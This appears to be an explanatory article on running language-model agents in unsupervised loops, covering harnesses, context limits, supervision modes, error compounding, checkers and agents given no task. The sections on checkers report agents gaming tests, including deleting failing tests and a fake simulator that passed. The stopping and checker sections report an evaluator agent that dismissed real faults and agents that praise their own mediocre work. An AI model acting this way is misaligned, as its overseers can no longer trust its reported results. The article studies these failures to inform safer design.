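# Running language models in autonomous loops without supervision: capabilities, economic uses and security risks

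## What an autonomous loop is and what "unsupervised" means

A large language model is a program that only takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. It becomes an *agent* when it is connected to tools through which it can act, such as a command line, a browser, an email account or a means of payment. An *autonomous loop* is a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and gives it the results as its next input. The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts the loop and grants it access. A loop runs *unsupervised* when no person approves its actions before they take effect, even if someone reads the logs later.

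Hobbyists popularized these loops in the spring of 2023. Companies now sell them as products, and some operators leave them running overnight. Systems called "autonomous" differ in how often they stop for a person's approval. Some stop at nearly every step, some never do, and most fall in between.

### How a text predictor comes to act

A language model only writes text, so it acts by writing requests that ordinary software, called the *harness*, carries out or refuses. A developer describes each tool in the model's input, along with the form that a request to use it must take. The model can then write a request in that form, for instance to run the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness reads the request, runs the command and adds the output to the model's input.

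*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single pass through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the input from general instructions, the list of tools, the rules on which commands need permission, the name of the current folder and finally the user's request. The input also describes the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the input, and calls the model again with the whole text. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool.

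Codex puts everything the model needs in each request, so the model doesn't have to retain anything between calls. The model appears to remember earlier steps because the harness sends the record of them again.

Suppose a folder holds average.py, a small program that averages a list of numbers, and two tests, one of which fails. The operator's goal is "Make the tests pass," which the loop can achieve in four calls.

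| Call | Text the model receives | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, descriptions of two tools ("run a command" and "replace a line"), the goal | A request to run the tests | Runs them and records the output: one test passes; the other expects 0 for an empty list but hits "division by zero" at line 2, `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` |
| 2 | All of the text from call 1, the request, the test output | A request to replace line 2 with `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | Changes the file and records "1 line replaced" |
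| 3 | All of the text from call 2, the edit, the confirmation | A request to run the tests again | Runs them and records "2 passed" |
| 4 | All of the text from call 3, the second request, the new test output | A sentence explaining that the program now returns 0 for an empty list | Finds no request for a tool and stops |

A chatbot could have suggested the same repair after call 2. The loop adds call 3, in which a test acts as the *checker* that determines whether the work is acceptable. If the repair had failed, the model would have received the error as text and could have tried again. But the loop doesn't restrict how the model reaches the goal. If the model had asked to delete the failing test, the same harness would have carried out the request, and the run would have ended with "1 passed".

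### When the history outgrows the model

Each call includes everything that came before it, so long loops become expensive. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If every pass adds *k* tokens, the *n*th call takes in about *nk* tokens, and *n* calls together take in *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. A hundred passes that each add 1,000 tokens therefore take in about 5 million in total, although the history itself is only 100,000 tokens long. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. But each input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model then grows only in proportion to the conversation's length.

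Reuse does not ease the other limit, the *context window*, which is the text a model can take into account in one call. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, and performance declines before it is full. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The decline is gradual and occurs in every model, though it is steeper in some than in others. One cause is that the model has to track *n*² pairwise relations among *n* tokens. Another is that training data contains more short texts than long ones. Anthropic therefore doubts that bigger windows alone will solve the problem.

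The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model write the summary and instructs it to keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and to drop redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Codex compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. Part of the replacement is encrypted, so an operator cannot read everything the agent carried over.

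A summary can leave out details that matter later, such as a restriction the operator mentioned in passing three hours earlier. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* treats this as a general weakness of compaction and trimming, since it is hard to know in advance which tokens later passes will need. The system it describes keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window, and the harness can fetch earlier parts of it on demand. The log preserves what the summary omits, but there may be nothing to prompt the agent to look up the right part.

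Agents can also keep notes in files. In an example from Anthropic, Claude played the video game Pokémon and recorded its objectives, maps of explored areas and running tallies over thousands of steps. After each reset of its context, it read the notes and resumed. An agent can also save space in its context window by handing work to a *sub-agent* that starts with an empty one. The sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and revises what the agent has stored. Models write all of these notes and summaries, and a mistake in one can outlast the session that produced it.

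### Stopping and starting again

In Codex, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, so the model in effect decides when the work is done. This is a weak guarantee that the work is complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it judged to be its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety" in its account of a harness for building whole applications. Agents also tend to praise their own mediocre work. Developers therefore add stopping conditions that do not depend on the working agent's judgment, such as a limit on the number of iterations or a test that must pass. The application-building harness used a second agent to click through the running program and grade it on several criteria. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the work went back to the first agent.

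The evaluator needed work too. In early runs it found real faults, then generated reasons to dismiss them and approved the result. Its developer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

The model calls and tool calls described so far form an *inner loop* within one session. An *outer loop* is a program that starts the agent again when a session ends. The simplest are short scripts, like the "Ralph Wiggum" method popular among programmers. A restarted agent has an empty context window. As Anthropic put it in a passage that VentureBeat quotes, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Files therefore have to carry information between sessions. In Anthropic's first version of this, an initial agent set up the project and broke it into a list of tasks. A coding agent then worked through the features one at a time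 and left files from which the next session could continue. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that a developer can build such a loop in an evening with a short script and one structured text file. Osmani thinks most of what the large companies sell is the work of making the pattern recoverable, secure and observable.

Whether to restart or compact depends on the model. A restart clears clutter from the context but loses anything not saved in the files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed restarts to do well on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Anthropic's developer dropped the restarts and ran the whole build in one session with compaction.

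### Degrees of supervision

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes most of the range of supervision. Manual mode is at the strict end. In it, the program shows a *permission prompt*, a request that a person approve an action, before most steps that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally makes no edits until the user accepts the whole proposal. Another mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without prior approval, and the user inspects the changes afterwards.

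An even looser arrangement requires approval only for risky actions. In one of its settings, Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a classifier, blocks actions that exceed the user's request or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. No person approves routine actions in auto mode, so the session is unsupervised for those actions, even though the classifier checks them.

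People can also review an agent's actions afterwards. OpenAI says that when its security staff handle an alert about Codex, an AI system reads the logs of requests, tool use and approvals, and people look at its analysis. This can explain an incident and help prevent the next one, but the action has already had its effect. At the least supervised extreme, Claude Code has a mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks, and Codex has a "full access" setting that, by OpenAI's definition, removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox.

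Approval and isolation are separate controls. Approval determines whether an action runs, while isolation in a sandbox limits what the action can reach. An operator might reasonably turn off all approval prompts for an agent confined to a disposable machine but keep them all for an agent that can spend money. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, the outcome depends on the harness. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code by default denies any tool call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for approval in advance.

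Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the user's role: operator (here, someone who directs every step), collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, while an observer can read the logs and use an emergency switch.

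Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one whose only tool is a calculator run in the background all day with no one watching.

Requiring users to approve actions does not ensure that they think about each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans they are shown. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the 97% alone is weak evidence of inattention. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which an outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the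 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product. The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people might be more careful when their own files are at risk. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval becoming a reflex, which is some reason to ask people for a few decisions about whole plans rather than hundreds about single commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of its customers in August 2026.

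How common unsupervised agents are depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous and repeats an earlier claim that fully autonomous ones are not yet in operation. That may be true of the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user cannot give any input. Someone who runs Claude Code with the checks off can still type a new instruction. But if "unsupervised" means that no person approves actions beforehand, unsupervised running is common. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, though many of those users may well be watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a usage study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often, a kind of supervision that permission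 settings don't record.

### The first loops

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of alternating thought, action and result. At step *t*, the model received a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the observations and actions so far, and chose the next action *a*ₜ. The new idea was to let the model also write free text as an action. This text, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and can guide later steps, for example by breaking a question into parts. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could also search for a page, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

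Looking things up kept the model closer to the facts. In a hand-checked sample of wrong answers, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools and none when it used ReAct. But with ReAct, the model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues stopped each run after five or seven steps, depending on the task, because more steps did not improve the results.

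AutoGPT and BabyAGI brought the idea to a large public. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI on 2 April. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a Latent Space essay from that month, stresses that both projects ran existing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, in a potentially endless loop and trained none of their own. AutoGPT split the user's goal into subtasks and worked on them with tools that could browse the web, post tweets and start further agents. By default it waited for a "yes" before each step, but it also had a continuous mode that skipped this check. Latent Space judged that mode very likely to go wrong.

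BabyAGI was much smaller, at first under 150 lines of code. *What is BabyAGI?*, by Belcic and Stryker, describes a cycle of three calls to the model. The first carries out the task at the top of a list, the second writes new tasks based on the result, and the third puts the list in order. The program stores the results in a database, which it searches for relevant material before the next task. The loop ends when the list is empty, which may never happen because every finished task can add new ones. The most notorious experiment of the period was ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent whose user told it to destroy humanity. It got as far as looking up nuclear weapons and posting hostile tweets.

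These early loops usually stalled or kept repeating steps. Context windows were small, so the model could easily redo a finished step once it had dropped out of the input. Lost history does not fully explain the repetition, because ReAct also repeated itself in runs of seven steps or fewer, when its earlier steps were still in context. Loops now finish long tasks. Anthropic's application builder, for example, produced working software in sessions of several hours without human intervention.

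## Why errors grow or get corrected when a model works from its own output

Early loops stalled within a few steps and current ones work for hours, but in both, the model reads a history that it largely wrote itself. A mistake in that history can spoil later steps, but the model can also correct it if something in the history exposes it.

### The compounding formula

The simplest model of a long run assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that nothing repairs an error. A run of *t* steps is free of errors with probability *p*ᵗ. The *horizon length* *H* is the number of steps a model completes without error with probability *s*, usually one half. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

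| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with probability 50% | Steps completed with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 10 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 100 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is nearly −(1 − *p*), so the horizon length at one half is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, removes nine errors out of ten and makes the run about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short tasks understate progress. The last column shows that an operator who wants to be 99% sure of a whole run can use a model that is right 99.9% of the time for only about ten steps.

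### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether accuracy per step stays constant when no planning or outside knowledge is needed. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running sum and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57.

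The experiment tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models did well over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had trouble doing both while keeping a running total.

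The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a model that correctly added a number to a wrong total still got credit. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone hurts accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of inserted errors rose. This tendency to make more errors when earlier ones are in the context is called *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost no accuracy from length, but the inserted errors still hurt them.

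Errors plausibly grow because training teaches a model to continue text in the likeliest way, and a page of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. In its formula, the error rate rises linearly with the number of steps, so success falls faster than it would at a constant error rate (*p*ᵗ), although the extra loss was modest over the 60 steps measured.

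Asking the models to recheck their totals at every turn helped little. The Gemma3 models improved at first, then filled their context windows with the extra text. Qwen3 models that reason before answering often made mistakes during the recheck. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs. That is rarely true of a software project.

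Training models to reason before they answer did remove the effect. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models with this training were as accurate when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were right. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect. The researchers suggest that the training rewarded models more for correct results than for plausible continuations. They also note that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning.

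The paper's best-known numbers come from a different test, in which a model received a long list of words at once and had to sum it with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Newer models have since replaced these, and each count describes a single answer, not a loop, but the results still illustrate the formula. If all steps were equally reliable, GPT-5 erred about once in 10,000 steps and Sonnet 4 about once in 2,000. Under that assumption, a difference of 0.04 percentage points in the error rate let GPT-5 complete about five times as many steps.

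Unlike in a running sum, an agent doing real work has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore read through failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

### Failed attempts still influence reasoning models

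Later experiments suggest that earlier errors still affect reasoning models to some extent. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of these models difficult problems along with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check those solutions first. Performance typically fell by 10 to 20%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, dropped from 52% to 18% on one set of competition problems. GPT-5 lost less than one point on the same set and about six on another. Telling the models that a solution was wrong did not solve the problem, and in an arithmetic puzzle their new attempts kept much of the structure of the failed one.

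GPT-OSS-20B's answers got worse when it revised them repeatedly, but taking a majority vote over fresh attempts improved its accuracy.

The running-sum results may differ because the seeded histories there contained only totals, which a model could ignore and recompute. A failed solution also contains a line of reasoning, which is probably harder to read closely without following. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found large losses in ordinary conversations too. With a mistake in the context and nobody to correct it, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance on mathematical problems and 40% on coding. In small open models, the damage grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Training such models on conversations with planted errors made them 43 to 60% better at coping with bad contexts than ordinary reinforcement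 learning did. So part of the weakness seems to come from how developers train models, and newer training may have reduced it.

This gives operators a reason to clear failed attempts from the context instead of letting the agent keep responding to them for fifty steps. But that history also contains values the agent needs.

### Keeping track of the state

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length code. The computation took 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. A single wrong digit makes the result wrong. If each step is 99% accurate, multiplying that accuracy over 196 steps predicts that 14% of runs will succeed. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%) were right.

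That comparison makes the model look better than it was, because it leaves out another 71 runs on those servers that never produced an answer. Some had looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that the researchers aborted. If all of them count as failures, the success rate is 20%, which corresponds to about 99.2% accuracy per step and is consistent with the simple formula. The more useful finding is that success collapsed when the harness stopped returning the model's own earlier reasoning to it, so good working notes help a long run in roughly the same way that failed attempts harm it.

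*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up on the running-sum work in October by testing what happens when a harness adds text before every step. The small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to number each record in a ledger of 400. It numbered them correctly in all 20 runs without added text, but made errors in all 20 runs with a block of irrelevant text before each record. Even adding a list of codes the model had already seen, which helped it spot duplicate records, caused numbering errors.

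Serval then set one past counter value ten too high. The model carried the wrong number forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When the harness stated the right value before every record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. Constant reminders also kept the irrelevant text from causing counter errors, at least over 200 steps. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later failed again.

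This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, and reasoning might change it. The reminders also came from a program that had the right answer, which a real harness often lacks. Still, a wrong value in a compaction summary is much like Serval's altered counter, since the model has little evidence that it is wrong. It seems safer to have ordinary software keep a count or a list of finished tasks where it can, and show the model the result.

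### Hard steps and silent errors

The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this assumption with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. The prompt explained the winning strategy. On the larger puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

This affects a common remedy, asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the horizon length grows from 69 steps to more than 2,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a method of this kind, splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. Its task was Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack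 of disks, and Pushkin and Abbé found that errors in that puzzle are rare at every step. But on a hard step in Checkers Jumping, taking more votes just confirms the same wrong move, and a model that is given only the current position can't detect the mistake later. Letting o4-mini work out eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed, and combining the predictions, raised its success on a 195-move puzzle from 0 to 76%.

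Agents repair many of their mistakes. In an experiment in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model made at least one invalid tool call in each of 20 runs, but 16 of the runs still succeeded. Under the simple formula, all 20 would have counted as failures. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse on details they had read about early on when no error message reminded them.

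Silent errors can last to the end of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An AI model annotated the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed. The results do suggest that having the evidence in the context is often not enough, and that something has to turn it into an error the agent can't ignore.

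### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that METR's data fit a version of the compounding formula in which minutes of human work replace steps. Under this formula, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, called a *constant hazard*, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by one time horizon. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts that it would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it reached 80% on 15-minute tasks, a difference within the margin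 of error.

If this is right, it suggests that long tasks are chains of parts, that failing any one part fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation. Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a very hard part, and perhaps only the hardest part matters. The simplest version of this account gives a success rate of *T*/(*T* + *t*) for a task of length *t* and a time horizon of *T*. The two accounts fit METR's data about equally well but imply different remedies, because checking every small step helps with occasional errors but does little for a part that the model cannot do at all. The post acknowledges that its account leaves out failures on easier parts, just as constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that constant hazard was a first approximation and that something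 better would probably replace it.

It did. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data. In that analysis the success rate is 2 to the power −(*t*/*T*)ᵏ. A constant hazard means *k* = 1, and a smaller *k* means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. The three formulas give these success rates:

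| Task length | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, *k* = 0.6 | Hardest part decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the time horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the time horizon | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Ten times the time horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The falling hazard in METR's data doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work, so it need not contradict self-conditioning, in which errors become more frequent. Sinha and colleagues followed single runs of identical steps, while METR's data compare different tasks. As Ord pointed out in 2025, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard overall even if the hazard within each task is constant, because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks early and the runs that continue are mostly on easy ones.

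They also give little information about high reliability. For an agent with a ten-hour time horizon, a constant hazard predicts 99% success on tasks of almost nine minutes, while a falling hazard with *k* = 0.6 predicts it on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than the falling-hazard curve and predicts 99% success on tasks twenty times as long. Ord calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right. An operator who needs 99% reliability would have to measure it on the actual job.

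### Correction by a checker

A checker can make accepted work more reliable because the loop can discard a failed attempt and start again. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and the checker passes all correct work but also passes incorrect work with probability *f*. Then accepted work is correct with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a model makes 1,000 attempts with *p* = 0.3, about 300 are right, and the checker accepts all of them. If the checker also accepts 2% of the 700 wrong attempts (*f* = 0.02), 14 get through, and about 96% of the accepted work is right. If it accepts 20% of them (*f* = 0.2), 140 get through, and about 68% of the accepted work is right. With a strict checker, most of the accepted work can be right even when the model usually fails.

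The result replaces *p* in the compounding formula. A project of 20 accepted pieces is entirely right about 40% of the time with the strict checker, and about once in 2,000 projects with the lax one. If the work is harder and only 3% of tries are right, even the strict checker's accepted work is right only 61% of the time, because there are many more wrong tries it could accept.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version that also covers checkers that reject some correct work. More tries make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling set by the formula. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling in programming tests. They ran code that had passed a basic set of tests through a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more code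 that passed the first set but failed the second, so *f* depends on the model as well as the checker. When they included a penalty for each hidden bug, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free.

A proof assistant checks each step of a formal proof and rejects invalid proofs, so *f* is essentially zero and a loop can keep trying for as long as the operator will pay. The loop can still prove the wrong statement if someone has formalized the problem badly. AI judges are much less dependable, and adding more of them helps less than one might expect. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

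### When the model can influence its checker

The formula treats *f* as a fixed property of the checker, but a model that is told why its work failed can adapt its next attempt. Error messages are usually meant to help the model fix the fault, but they can also help it pass the test without fixing the fault.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a set of checkers for coding agents. Most of the defects caused checkers to reject good work. But one checker, for a fluid-flow simulator, gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported a constant zero for a quantity it was supposed to compute. The three strongest models did write real simulators, so capable models don't always take such shortcuts, but their high scores were not proof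 that they had written real simulators.

A small flaw in a checker can let through most wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generated large numbers of wrong answers to probe deliberately faulty checkers. The faulty mathematics checker accepted a response if the right number appeared anywhere before the final answer, and it passed 83% of the wrong answers. A strict version passed none. These answers were meant to find weaknesses, so 83% isn't a typical rate for ordinary mistakes. It is closer to what a loop might face if the model had learned where the weaknesses are. With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.83, accepted work is right only 34% of the time, compared with 30% without a checker.

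An agent with access to the test files can also delete a failing test. If it does this in a tenth of its failed tries, the strict checker's *f* rises from 0.02 to about 0.12, and the share of accepted work that is right falls from 96% to 78%. Stroebl and colleagues warn that the same result can develop more slowly when developers train models against flawed checkers and the models learn to exploit the flaws. Keeping the final tests where the agent can neither read nor edit them stops it from deleting them, but doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing.

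### Harm that another try cannot undo

All of this assumes that a failed attempt wastes only time and money. Some steps can do permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment, which the agent can't correct later. If each step has a probability *q* of causing such harm, the chance of it happening at least once in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance over 5,000 steps is about 39%, even if the agent repairs every ordinary mistake.

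Restarting the agent doesn't lower the risk, because a hundred runs of 50 steps carry the same risk as one run of 5,000. A test that runs after the action doesn't lower it either. Only a safeguard that acts beforehand can, such as a block on the command or a sandbox that keeps the file out of reach. If a filter stopped 89% of the harmful actions, as Claude Code's auto mode did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, the 39% risk would fall to about 5%.

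The rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an example, and real risk is unlikely to be spread evenly across loops. Suppose it all falls on one loop in ten, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. The average rate per step is unchanged, but only about 10% of the loops would do any harm, and those would tend to do it several times. An operator whose agent has run safely for months may have a safe setup, or may not yet have given it the kind of task in which agents delete things.

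Restoring the agent's memory from a backup doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. Of their 95 failed runs, restoring the agent would have been enough in 35. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. Restoring can also cause further damage, because an agent that has lost its record of a payment may send it a second time.

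## What models do in a loop with no task

A checker can only correct a loop that has a goal to check against, and some loops have none. An agent may finish its work while the loop keeps running, or get an instruction so vague that it has to choose its own task. Its next actions then depend mostly on the model's tendencies and on what it has already written. Several researchers have removed the task on purpose to see what models do without one.

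### Agents told to do what they want

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents in a loop and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, which became part of its input for the next. Its only tools let it store entries in a lasting memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not usually start conversations. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

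| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent on experiments on itself | Runs spent on philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run of o3, the agent started with how ants find routes by laying scent trails. It proposed "negative" trails that mark routes to avoid, designed an algorithm around them, worked out the mathematics of a small case and wrote a simulation it could not run. In the last cycle, it checked the code line by line and found four bugs. In a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent tested whether it could predict its own actions. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. It then revised the experiment to predict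 only the type of action. In a run of Opus 4.1, the agent started with the question of whether its identity persisted between cycles, then moved on to Gödel's theorems, theories of consciousness and chaos theory.

Szeider describes some models as adopting one pattern "deterministically", but three runs are too few to establish that. A model that chose projects two-thirds of the time would still choose them in all three runs about 30% of the time. The setup also encouraged introspection, because the instructions included the line "You exist in cycles" and the agent had little to examine except its memory and its operator. The operator's replies also steered some runs. After one operator mentioned being mortal, an Opus agent focused on finitude at the end of its run.

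No run included a request for more capabilities or an attempt to continue past the end of the session, although the agents had no tools for continuing. Szeider also had the models rate, on a ten-point scale, how much conscious experience each run's history showed. The same history could score from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it, so the ratings mostly reflect how each model tends to answer such questions. Szeider attributes the behavior to training on human writing and doesn't claim that the agents are conscious.

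### The loop as a repeated function

A loop that only rewrites a sentence is easier to analyze. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, treats such a loop as a function applied again and again:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the text after *t* steps, and *F* inserts that text into a fixed prompt and calls the model. The same input can give different outputs because the model picks its words partly at random, so the mathematics of repeated functions applies only loosely.

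An *attractor* is a pattern of content or style that a repeated process settles into from many starting points. Tacheny distinguishes three regimes. In a contractive loop, the text settles into one region of meaning. In an oscillatory loop, it cycles among several regions. In an exploratory loop, it keeps moving without settling.

Tacheny told these apart with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A series of steps counted as a stable cluster if each text had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before, where 1 means identical, and no text was too far from the cluster's center. Tacheny allowed up to two violations in a row.

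The experiment ran a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, for 50 steps under each of two prompts, starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. The first prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. Each version's similarity to the previous one was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original leveled off at about 0.75. With cluster size set to medium, the text moved from one cluster to another around step 20 and stayed there. The second prompt was to summarize the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Each version's similarity to the previous one was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no cluster formed.

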